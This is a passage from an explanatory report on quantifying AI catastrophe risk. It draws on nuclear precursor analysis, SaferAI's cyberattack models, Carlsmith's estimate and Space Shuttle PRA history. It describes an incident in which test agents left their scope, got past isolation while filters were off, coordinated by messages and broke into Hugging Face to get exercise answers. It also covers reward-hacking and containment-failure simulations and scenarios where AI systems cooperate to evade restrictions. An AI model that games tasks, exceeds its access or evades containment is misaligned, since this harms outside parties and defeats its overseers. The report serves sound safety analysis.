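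These delays also allow a rough estimate of whether OpenAI could have stopped a similar intrusion. Its alert came about eight days after the intrusion began. The NRC treated the single response time it observed at Palo Verde as the median. If we do the same with the eight days, and assume that detection times have a log standard deviation of 1, the chance of an alert within the 13 hours the agents needed is under 1 percent. OpenAI has since changed its monitoring, so this estimate applies only to the old system.

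### How close the incident came to a severe outcome

To apply the NRC's procedure, an analyst first has to choose a severe outcome, and can use the one defined earlier, which is more than $1 billion in losses, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, within 30 days. The analyst then assigns a probability of 1 to each failure that occurred: the agents went out of scope, isolation failed, and OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents before they broke into another company. The failure of the product filters also gets a probability of 1. They were unavailable for the same kind of reason as the fire pump at Duane Arnold.

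Three branches remain, and only the first has any direct evidence:

- **Hugging Face's defenders fail to stop the agents.** If the incident counts as one success in one trial, updating a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a mean failure probability of one third and a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 0.78. This assumes that the defenders stopped the agents and that the agents didn't simply finish.
- **The agents cause severe damage if nobody stops them.** There is no basis for a number. The agents wanted answers to an exercise, so severe damage would probably have been a side effect, such as faulty code reaching many of Hugging Face's users. An analyst might try 0.001 and 0.1.
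- **Users and other companies fail to limit the damage.** There is no basis for a number here either, because the incident never got that far. An analyst might try 0.1 and 1.

Multiplying the three low values gives 0.000003, and multiplying the three high values gives 0.078, which is more than 25,000 times as large. All three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the range would still cover a factor of several hundred. The 90 percent range for Duane Arnold covers a factor of 20. An analyst who published a single figure for the Hugging Face incident would mostly be reporting a guess about what the agents would have done next.

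The calculation shows that evidence about the second branch would help most, because that branch contributes the most uncertainty. OpenAI could replay the incident in a simulation with no defenders to see whether the agents stop once they have their answers. Anthropic has already replayed parts of its own incident with Mythos 5, though a model that recognises it is in a simulation may behave differently.

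An analyst can estimate how much a safeguard would have reduced the risk without knowing the total risk. OpenAI says that the protections it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If those protections would have failed to stop 10 percent of such attempts, switching them on would have reduced the risk by a factor of ten, whether the true risk was closer to 0.000003 or to 0.078. But OpenAI made this judgement after the event, and an analyst would need tests to support the 10 percent figure.

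The defective isolation was also a degraded condition, and it overlapped with the planned removal of the filters. The NRC examined a similar combination at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where an operator mistakenly disabled one of two cooling systems in May 2024 while the other was out for maintenance. The overlap lasted four minutes, and the NRC judged the risk too low for the event to count as a precursor. At OpenAI, cybersecurity tests ran without the filters for most of the 24 days from 26 June to 20 July, while agents were repeatedly able to get past the isolation. To calculate the added risk, an analyst would also need to know how many tests ran in that time and how often the agents went out of scope.

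### What an AI precursor programme would need

The NRC had an advantage when it started because the law already required plant owners to report failures. Sattison adds that the agency keeps inspectors at every plant and that the penalties for not reporting are severe, so almost all owners comply. In AI, SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents may be too narrow for this purpose. Nobody was hurt in May when agents reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

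Reports also need to cover the failure of a single safeguard, even when no incident follows. American nuclear plants usually don't have to report the failure of one part of a system that has a working backup, and the NRC acknowledges that its analysts can miss overlapping faults as a result. If AI companies reported only agents that went out of scope, a monitor that was off for 30 days would not appear in the data.

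Analysts need a common model to compare incidents at different companies. It could be simple at first. The NRC began with one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor types, covering four initiating events, and did not have separate models for most plants until the 1990s. An AI programme might start with one tree for agents in ordinary use and another for agents in testing, where companies often switch safeguards off. Analysts would still have to guess many of the probabilities, but they would apply the same guesses to every company. The results might be good enough to rank incidents, but not to compare them with a risk limit.

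The analyst should also be independent of the company. OpenAI arranged an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, which published a 91-page analysis in August 2026. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the intrusion and the messages the agents used to coordinate it, but not the decision not to stop the test in June or the alert on 19 July, both of which an analyst would need to judge the human response. The NRC's analysts include every failure they find, whenever it came to light, and the plant's owner can comment but can't set the scope.

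A numerical reporting threshold could come later. The NRC selected precursors by written criteria until its analysis of 1987 events, when it first used a probability threshold. The early criteria included any event that involved two or more failures or did not go as the plant's designers expected. OpenAI's problems in May, June and early July, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, would probably have met similar criteria.

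Even so, a programme working at the NRC's usual pace would have been too slow. Hunter completed the Duane Arnold analysis almost seven months after the storm, while only 46 days passed between 26 May and the start of the Hugging Face intrusion. The NRC also makes a rougher assessment within several days of a serious event, to decide how closely to inspect the plant. For AI, that quick assessment may be more useful than the full analysis, especially if someone has the authority to stop a test because of it.

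## Quantified AI risk models published so far

The estimate for the Hugging Face incident ranged over a factor of more than 25,000 because two of its three branches had no data behind them. Models of catastrophic AI risk have similar gaps in their data, and most published models fill them with expert judgement. The most detailed models cover cyberattacks, where records of past crime provide a starting point.

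### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method for quantifying AI risk (Murray et al.). SaferAI intends the method for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

The modellers first choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. There are 560 possible combinations, so the modellers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and keep a small representative set.

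Second, they split each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{Yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

They split the probability of success further, into the steps an attacker has to complete. Third, they use crime statistics and case studies to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. An outside expert reviews these baseline figures. To test whether such a review works, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

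Fourth, they pick a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for each factor. Fifth, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty from that benchmark. For each task, they estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve it but nothing harder. These estimates link benchmark scores to risk, so the modellers can estimate the risk from a new AI model from its score. Sixth, they combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

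Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20 percent, annual damage increases by about $107 million. Counting only the higher probability of success would put the increase at $20 million.

The method allows for some dependence between steps. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and the benchmark score affects many steps at once. Each round of the simulation also takes all its values from the same expert, so one person's optimism about AI affects every step of the attack. But each step, like a two-way branch in an event tree, records only success or failure, so an intruder who got in with an administrator's password counts the same as one who got in with a junior employee's.

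### What the cyberattack models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. They took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For each scenario, they compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks.

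In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. Expected damage was generally even higher with the hypothetical AI.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of how the estimates were made. The AI-simulated experts that supplied the numbers often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean. For example, if a lognormal distribution keeps a median loss of $1 million but its log standard deviation falls from 1.4 to 0.5, its mean loss falls from about $2.7 million to $1.1 million.

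The number of attackers contributed most to the increases in some scenarios, and the probability of success or the damage contributed most in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues divided the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's change. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies the probability of success by 1.5, expected damage triples, and the number of attackers gets log 2 / log 3, or about 63 percent, of the credit.

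Among the attack steps, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagreed.

The benchmarks are also out of date. The method requires benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, because otherwise the scores can't distinguish between strong models. Cybench almost certainly no longer meets this condition. The best models solved 12.5 percent of its tasks in May 2024 and about 55 percent by October 2025, and in 2026 AI agents broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. BountyBench may remain useful for longer, because the best score used in the study was 12.5 percent.

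The estimates for the hypothetical AI probably now apply to factors that depend on Cybench. Any stronger model would get the same estimates, because a score can't go above 100 percent. To distinguish between such models, the modellers would have to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

### Human and AI-simulated experts

Asking experts for estimates takes a lot of their time. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The experts worked separately at first, discussed their differences in a workshop and then made the estimates again. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted.

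For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The ransomware scenario is the only one that both groups estimated:

| | Human experts | AI-simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | – | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
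| Numbers of attackers, attempts and damage | Varied widely, especially for more capable AI | Up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total damage | In some cases more than ten times the simulated figure | Much smaller |
| Uncertainty | Grew with AI capability | Little pattern |

The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, if human experts would have disagreed with the simulated ones in the same way. But the human experts were not necessarily right. The mean of their estimated damage was above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very high values had a large effect on it. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes made the mistake of giving a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one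 could.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants had mixed views on simulated experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biology, so some participants wanted to know whether AI could stand in for such experts. But an AI model used to estimate AI risk may share the blind spots of the model it assesses, and a more capable one might deliberately bias its answers. Professional forecasters are another option and tend to be well calibrated, but it is unclear whether they know enough to estimate, for example, how much a model helps with one step of an attack.

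### A network for thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for developers or regulators who want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, rather than how much damage it will do. The paper aims to make the vague capability thresholds in developers' frameworks measurable.

Their sample threshold is that AI either changes attackers' methods so much that attackers outpace defenders, or rapidly changes the threat landscape. They judge whether defenders are keeping up by how easily defenders can limit attacks and recover from them. Analysts then break the threshold into measurable variables, such as the volume of phishing emails or the quality of email filters, and link the ones that affect each other. Each expert estimate counts as a number of imaginary observations, as in a Beta prior, so real data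 gradually outweighs it.

The main advantage is that defences are variables in the network, so analysts can change them. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54 percent of people clicked on a link in a phishing email that AI had written and targeted automatically, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails without raising any false alarms. Suppose that a company's present filter stops 90 percent of phishing emails, and that people click at the same rate whichever emails get through:

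| Attack | Filter | Share of phishing emails that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Present filter | 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% |
| AI-written | Present filter | 0.10 × 0.54 = 5.4% |
| AI-written | AI filter | 0.0275 × 0.54 = 1.5% |

A model that assumed the present filter would predict 4.5 times as many successful emails, while one that included the new filter would predict only 25% more. The new filter's real benefit would probably be smaller, because attackers would adapt to it.

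Standard Bayesian networks can't represent that kind of back-and-forth because their links can't form loops, and the large number of probabilities they need is also a problem here. The published phishing network is only an illustration. It ends when an employee opens a malicious email, and Jackson and colleagues don't report a probability for the threshold as a whole.

SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two proposals differ mainly in what they estimate. SaferAI's models estimate how much AI adds to yearly damage and which part of an attack it helps most. The threshold network estimates how likely it is that attackers have got ahead of defenders and which defence would do most to prevent this. Once someone has filled in its numbers, the threshold network would be more directly useful to a regulator deciding whether to pause a release. SaferAI's models give results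 in dollars, so they would be more useful to a bank deciding how much to spend on protection against ransomware.

### Earlier models of AI catastrophe

Researchers had applied similar methods to much more extreme outcomes before either proposal. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree whose top event is a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. The tree covers AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and includes measures people could take to prevent the catastrophe. It provides a structure for calculating the risk, but Barrett and Baum left the probabilities to later work.

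The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did put numbers on such a chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically (0.65).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (0.8).
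3. It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (0.4).
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do great harm (0.65).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (0.4).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (0.95).

The product is about 0.05. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Critics object that long chains like this tend to give answers that are too low. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, and they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Small errors then multiply. If six steps each have a true probability of 0.9, the product is 0.53, but a cautious estimator who gives each step 0.7 gets only 0.12. A chain also leaves out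 other routes to the same outcome.

Splitting an estimate into steps doesn't cause this bias if the conditional probabilities are right, and a single overall guess can be biased too. One check is to estimate the same outcome with fewer steps. Another is to build a second chain of steps for the opposite outcome. If someone's chains give a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of avoiding it, the two add up to only 25 percent, so at least one chain is wrong or incomplete.

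In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of their work, SaferAI's modellers say they don't ask experts only for the total risk because a total would not show which factors the risk comes from or where experts disagree. They accept that the evidence on whether splitting the risk into factors improves accuracy is old and may not apply to their models.

The bias probably matters less for SaferAI's main results than for Carlsmith's. If experts underestimate the success of attacks by the same factor with and without AI, the error cancels in the ratio of the two estimates, but the estimated damage in dollars would still be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed model will miss some routes that experts might have included in a broader estimate. They therefore usually ask for one probability per tactic, and split a tactic into techniques only when AI affects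 those techniques differently.

### Models of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. SaferAI's method is hard to apply to this risk because a world without AI has no baseline rate of AI systems escaping control. There is also no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK that lists the steps an AI system would take to escape.

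The Hugging Face incident has since prompted at least one numerical model. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated a chain of five events. An agent tries to raise its test score by a prohibited route, escapes containment, gains usable access to another system and keeps that access long enough to act. Monitoring and authorisation checks then fail to stop it before it affects someone outside. Ozer and colleagues ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of safeguards:

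| Safeguards | Runs that ended in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| All strong | 0.3% |

Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and did not fit them to any data, so the percentages are not forecasts. Even the comparison between safeguards partly reflects how they built the model. Monitoring affects two of the five events and isolation affects only one, which gives monitoring an advantage.

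Ozer and colleagues tested their conclusions by running the model 300 times, each time randomly changing every coefficient by up to 25 percent. Strong safeguards of every kind came out best in every run. That ranking was almost certain to hold, because changes of that size can't turn a helpful safeguard into a harmful one. The test is more informative about the size of the benefit, which ranged from a 74 to a 98 percent reduction in incidents.

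The model handles the dependence between events that comes from the agent's capability well. The simulation draws capability once per run and uses it for four of the five events, so a very capable agent is more likely to succeed at each of those four. Capability also had the strongest correlation with incidents when all the safeguards were weak.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives each AI model a score for loss-of-control risk and compares the scores with how often the models fail in simulated scenarios. The scenarios include pursuing a hidden goal and cooperating with other AI systems to get around restrictions. If the scores match the failure rates well, they would help a developer rank its models by risk. To estimate the yearly frequency of failures, the developer would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use.

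Most of the information needed to model AI catastrophe is missing, so it may be more honest to give a range than a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has three visible faces, one of them with a star. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and it could be as high as four in six if all the hidden faces have stars. Answering one in three means assuming that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones.

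### How each model counts recovery

The models stop at different end states and give different amounts of credit for what happens on the way there:

| Model | End state | Source of numbers | Dependence | Recovery | Mitigation | Omitted causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Yearly economic damage | Crime records, human and simulated experts | Shared benchmark scores; each step given the previous one | Built into past losses | Built into past losses | Attacks outside the nine scenarios |
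| Phishing network | Employee opens a malicious email | None published for the threshold | Links between variables | In the threshold but after the network's end state | In the threshold but after the network's end state | Anything without a variable |
| Barrett and Baum's fault tree | Superintelligence catastrophe | None | AND and OR gates | No numerical credit | No numerical credit | AI that doesn't improve itself |
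| Carlsmith's six steps | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | One author's judgement | Each step given all earlier ones | Part of step 5 | Almost none | Other routes, such as misuse |
| Ozer and colleagues' simulation | Incident outside the developer | Assumptions | Shared capability and monitoring | Revoking access, stopping the agent late | None | Incidents that start another way |

SaferAI's models credit recovery only implicitly, through records of losses from ransomware victims who restored whatever they could from backups. The average loss in those records is therefore already lower than it would be without backups. This causes a problem only if backups work less well against AI-assisted attacks than they did before. For example, if an attack costs $400,000 when the victim can restore its data and $2 million when it can't, and 75 percent of victims can restore theirs, the average loss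 is $800,000. If faster attacks reduce that share to 50 percent, the average rises to $1.2 million. An expert who considered only how much AI could raise ransom demands would miss this increase.

In the phishing example, leaving out recovery could make AI appear to cross the threshold when it hasn't. AI-written emails succeeded 4.5 times as often against the present filter, but the number of serious incidents would stay the same if the company also cut its rate of failure to contain intruders from, say, 45 to 10 percent. A network that ended at the opened email would include the increase in successful emails but not the improvement in containment.

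Carlsmith's fifth step accounts for the chance that people notice the problem and correct it in time. If he had given no credit for this or for anything else that might stop the harm from spreading, the step would have a probability of 1 and the total would rise from about 5 percent to about 13 percent. Barrett and Baum's tree has no numbers, but anyone who adds them will have to decide how much credit to give each preventive measure.

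In Ozer and colleagues' simulation, the last two events give credit for revoking the agent's access and for stopping it late. If all five events were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.48 to produce the 2.5 percent result, and removing the last two would raise the result to about 11 percent. The simulation gives no credit for anything the victim does after the incident begins. Hugging Face disabled an affected service and removed the agents' access, which may have limited the harm, but the simulation would count the incident the same way if Hugging Face had done nothing.

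A model that keeps the number of events separate from their size makes such differences easier to see. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows one from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i$$

where *L* is the total loss over a period, *N* is the random number of events and *Z_i* is the loss from event *i*. Recovery that stops events from happening reduces *N*, while mitigation reduces *Z*. In the simplest version, the losses have an exponential distribution.

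Suppose there is one event every ten years on average, and losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $250 million. An event has a 1.8 percent chance of costing more than $1 billion, so a loss that large happens about 0.0018 times a year. If better recovery halves the number of events, the frequency falls to 0.0009. If better mitigation halves every loss instead, it falls to about 0.00003, even though both improvements halve the expected loss. Mitigation has such a large effect here because very large losses are extremely rare in an exponential distribution. If such losses were more common, as they may well be for AI, halving every loss might do little more than halve the frequency.

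## Checking an assessment against experience

Nobody can compare the published models of AI catastrophe with outcomes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle allow a better test, because analysts estimated their failure rates and some reactors and shuttles later failed.

### Core damage in 15,000 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this with the worldwide record of three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. The actual frequency was four times the estimate overall, and ten times the estimate over the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile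 Island and Chernobyl.

Other analysts get different rates from the same history. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count each damaged reactor at Fukushima separately. A review by NRC staff covers several more counts, including three by the physicist Thomas Cochran:

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
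|---|---|---|---|
| World, including early reactors (Cochran, 2011) | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| World, without questionable cases (Cochran, 2012) | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
| World, Fukushima as three accidents (Wheatley and colleagues) | 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 |
| World, Fukushima as one accident (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
| Only boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's (Cochran, 2011) | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
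| United States only (NRC) | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |

Owners' assessments of 61 American reactors gave lower frequencies, from 0.04 to 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with an average of about 0.5. If that average held for every reactor in the world, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. At 0.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be about one in 2,000.

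NRC staff reject this comparison because it treats all reactors alike. Even within the United States, the estimates for different plants vary by more than a factor of ten. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no American company ever built, and American plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island. It is also unclear whether one tsunami that damaged three reactors should count as three accidents. When a member of the public asked the NRC to use a worldwide rate for the Davis-Besse plant, the staff refused for these reasons. They do accept that analysts should re-examine their models when the two kinds of estimate differ greatly.

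Wheatley and colleagues think the pooling is more reasonable than that, because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards, and every major accident had a precursor elsewhere. To get a larger sample, they added up the conditional core damage probabilities of past precursors and divided by the reactor-years. By this measure, the estimated core damage frequency of American reactors fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island and has averaged 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years since 1980, which is close to the owners' figure.

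But this test is not independent, because analysts calculate the precursor probabilities with the same kind of model. The NRC calls its precursor programme only "a partial check" on the scenarios in its assessments. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

The American record alone doesn't show whether the estimates are too low. One accident in 3,840 reactor-years gives a 90 percent range for core damage frequency of 0.1 to 8 per 10,000 reactor-years, which includes the owners' average. The 3,440 reactor-years since 1980 without core damage show only that the frequency is below about 9 per 10,000. The worldwide record is fairly good evidence that the early estimates were too low, but there is much less evidence about whether today's estimates for American plants are too low.

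### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

Before the *Challenger* accident in January 1986, NASA managers thought the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report reproduced on collectSPACE. NASA's director of shuttle operations gave the agency's earlier figure as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' 1 in 100,000 had been right, and 39 percent if the risk had been the engineers' 1 in 100.

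We can learn little about PRA from the managers' figure, because they had not used it. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* says that NASA stopped analysing risk during the Apollo programme, when the estimates were alarming, and then avoided risk analysis when designing the Shuttle. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that one Apollo study put the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely at less than 5 percent. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. Unless later design changes made an enormous difference, that estimate was far too pessimistic.

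*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used NASA's final Shuttle model, which drew on 30 years of knowledge, to estimate the risk at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report its estimate of the chance of losing the crew on the first flight as 1 in 12. The newspaper gave slightly higher figures from NASA's study: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s. At those odds, there was only a 7 percent chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimates are somewhat too high. Even so, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of roughly ten and the managers by a factor of roughly 10,000.

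Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during those first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after the accidents. But the estimated risk rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the shuttle.

A fairer test of PRA is to ask what a detailed assessment would have found just before *Challenger*. Benjamin and colleagues estimated this by adjusting the retrospective model. They lowered the probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes, which caused the two shuttle losses, to the values analysts assigned after years of fixes. The full retrospective risk was about five times the risk in the adjusted model. This ratio compares two versions of one model, so it is only a rough measure of what the analysts would have missed.

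Other rockets show a similar pattern. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no gap because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have removed many early causes of failure.

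Benjamin and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for risks that are unknown or that analysts underestimate. If the company in the example multiplied its estimate of 0.002 severe outcomes a year by four to ten, as the reactor comparison suggests, it would get 0.008 to 0.02, above its limit of 0.005. Nobody knows whether these factors apply to AI. In the rocket data, the risk halved after about 40 flights as engineers fixed each newly discovered cause. A company that replaces its model every few months might lose much of this benefit.

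### Why critics distrust the totals

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that a problem spreads before people can understand it. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the Reactor Safety Study had not allowed for such poor diagnostic equipment.

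Perrow also argued that extra safeguards can create new interactions. An ordinary event tree rarely shows these interactions. Suppose the company builds a tool that can shut down any agent and gives it access to every system. The tree includes the tool as another branch that lowers the risk, but one faulty command through the tool could now stop the whole company.

The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a different objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software treated a signal from the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown and switched off the engines too early. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

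AI safeguards can fail in this way too. Suppose the company's monitor ignores any action the permission check allows, and the permission check allows any action the monitor has not flagged. Both work as designed, but neither examines the action. A fault tree could include this loop only if the analyst had already noticed it.

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer argues that tests and calculations cannot establish failure rates as low as those claimed for airliners and reactors, because experts must always judge whether the tests resemble reality. Airliners are very safe, but he thinks this is because manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from crashes over a huge number of flights. Reactor manufacturers have no comparable operating experience to learn from.

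WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana's criticism of manufacturers' estimates for new reactor designs, such as one core melt in about two million reactor-years for Westinghouse's AP1000. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that figure would take six million reactor-years without a core melt, about 400 times the world's experience so far.

In an earlier paper, *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer described how experts protect such estimates after an accident. They may say that the reactor was different, that its operators broke the rules or that engineers have since fixed the problem. The NRC's objections to worldwide rates fit this pattern. The objections may still be correct, since Chernobyl was different and American plants did change. But if analysts find a reason to exclude every accident, no accident can show that an estimate was wrong. They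 could avoid this by writing down, before an accident, which reactors the estimate covers and what would count against it.

### What practitioners claim instead

Practitioners reply that the total is not the main product. NRC staff write that PRA models "do not predict the future" and that an assessment is valuable partly because it shows how accidents could happen. They also rely on estimates of how much a change to a plant alters its core damage frequency. Because the same model produces the figures before and after the change, many of its errors cancel. Wheatley and colleagues agree that the method is better for comparing options than for estimating absolute risk.

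Good evidence supports part of this reply. A French study in 1990 found that reactors could be about as risky while shut down as at full power, which led regulators to examine a danger they had neglected. The component failure rates used in assessments generally match operating records. For four of five types of safety system, the estimated reliability was also reasonably consistent with experience. Reactor owners have used assessments to find improvements, although some of the fall in estimated risk since the 1990s is due to better modelling.

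The record gives less support to the claim that a PRA can rank risks correctly even when its total is wrong. The Reactor Safety Study correctly drew attention to small leaks and operator error. But a detailed PRA of the Shuttle before *Challenger* would probably have ranked booster failure too low, because the reduction Benjamin and colleagues made to its probability represents what analysts had not understood. Managers who followed that ranking would have spent their money on reducing other risks.

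Omitting a cause of failure can make the ranking of options wrong if one option, such as giving agents access to fewer systems, also reduces the risk from that cause. If none of the options affects the omitted cause, the ranking stays the same.

The evidence on Perrow's theory is mixed as well. Three Mile Island fits it closely, but the precursor record suggests that reactors became much safer while remaining complex and tightly coupled. The theory predicts no particular accident rate, so a long period without accidents can hardly disprove it. Leveson's and Downer's arguments have more direct support, since Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three reactor accidents to causes that existing assessments did not cover. They count Fukushima as a known risk, which is generous because the Reactor Safety Study gave no numerical estimate for earthquakes and other external events.

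### Comparing STPA with fault trees

Leveson developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that don't begin with a broken part. Analysts first list the losses and dangerous states they want to avoid. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, such as people or software, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

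- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it causes danger
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they look for why a controller might do this, including wrong beliefs about the system. For the company's command to stop an agent, they would find that the response team might not give it because nobody raised an alert, and that stopping the agent halfway through a database update could corrupt the records. The company's event tree includes the first problem but counts the second as a success.

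Leveson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2014) applied STPA to an aircraft wheel-brake system in *A Comparison of STPA and the ARP 4761 Safety Assessment Process*. The industry standard ARP 4761 already contained a worked example for the same system, including fault trees:

| | Fault trees in the standard | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A failure, such as loss of all wheel braking | An unsafe command, such as no braking after landing |
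| Typical finding | Normal, alternate and emergency braking all fail | On a wet runway, pulsing wheel-speed signals lead the automatic brake to calculate that the aircraft has already slowed enough |
| Pilots | Mostly outside the analysis | Controllers whose commands can also be unsafe |
| Result | A probability to compare with a target | Design requirements, with no probabilities |

Analysts using STPA found problems that the fault trees had left out, but STPA's inventor led the comparison. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and a third method to three systems. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Both studies measured what analysts listed, so neither could show how many accidents the longer list would prevent.

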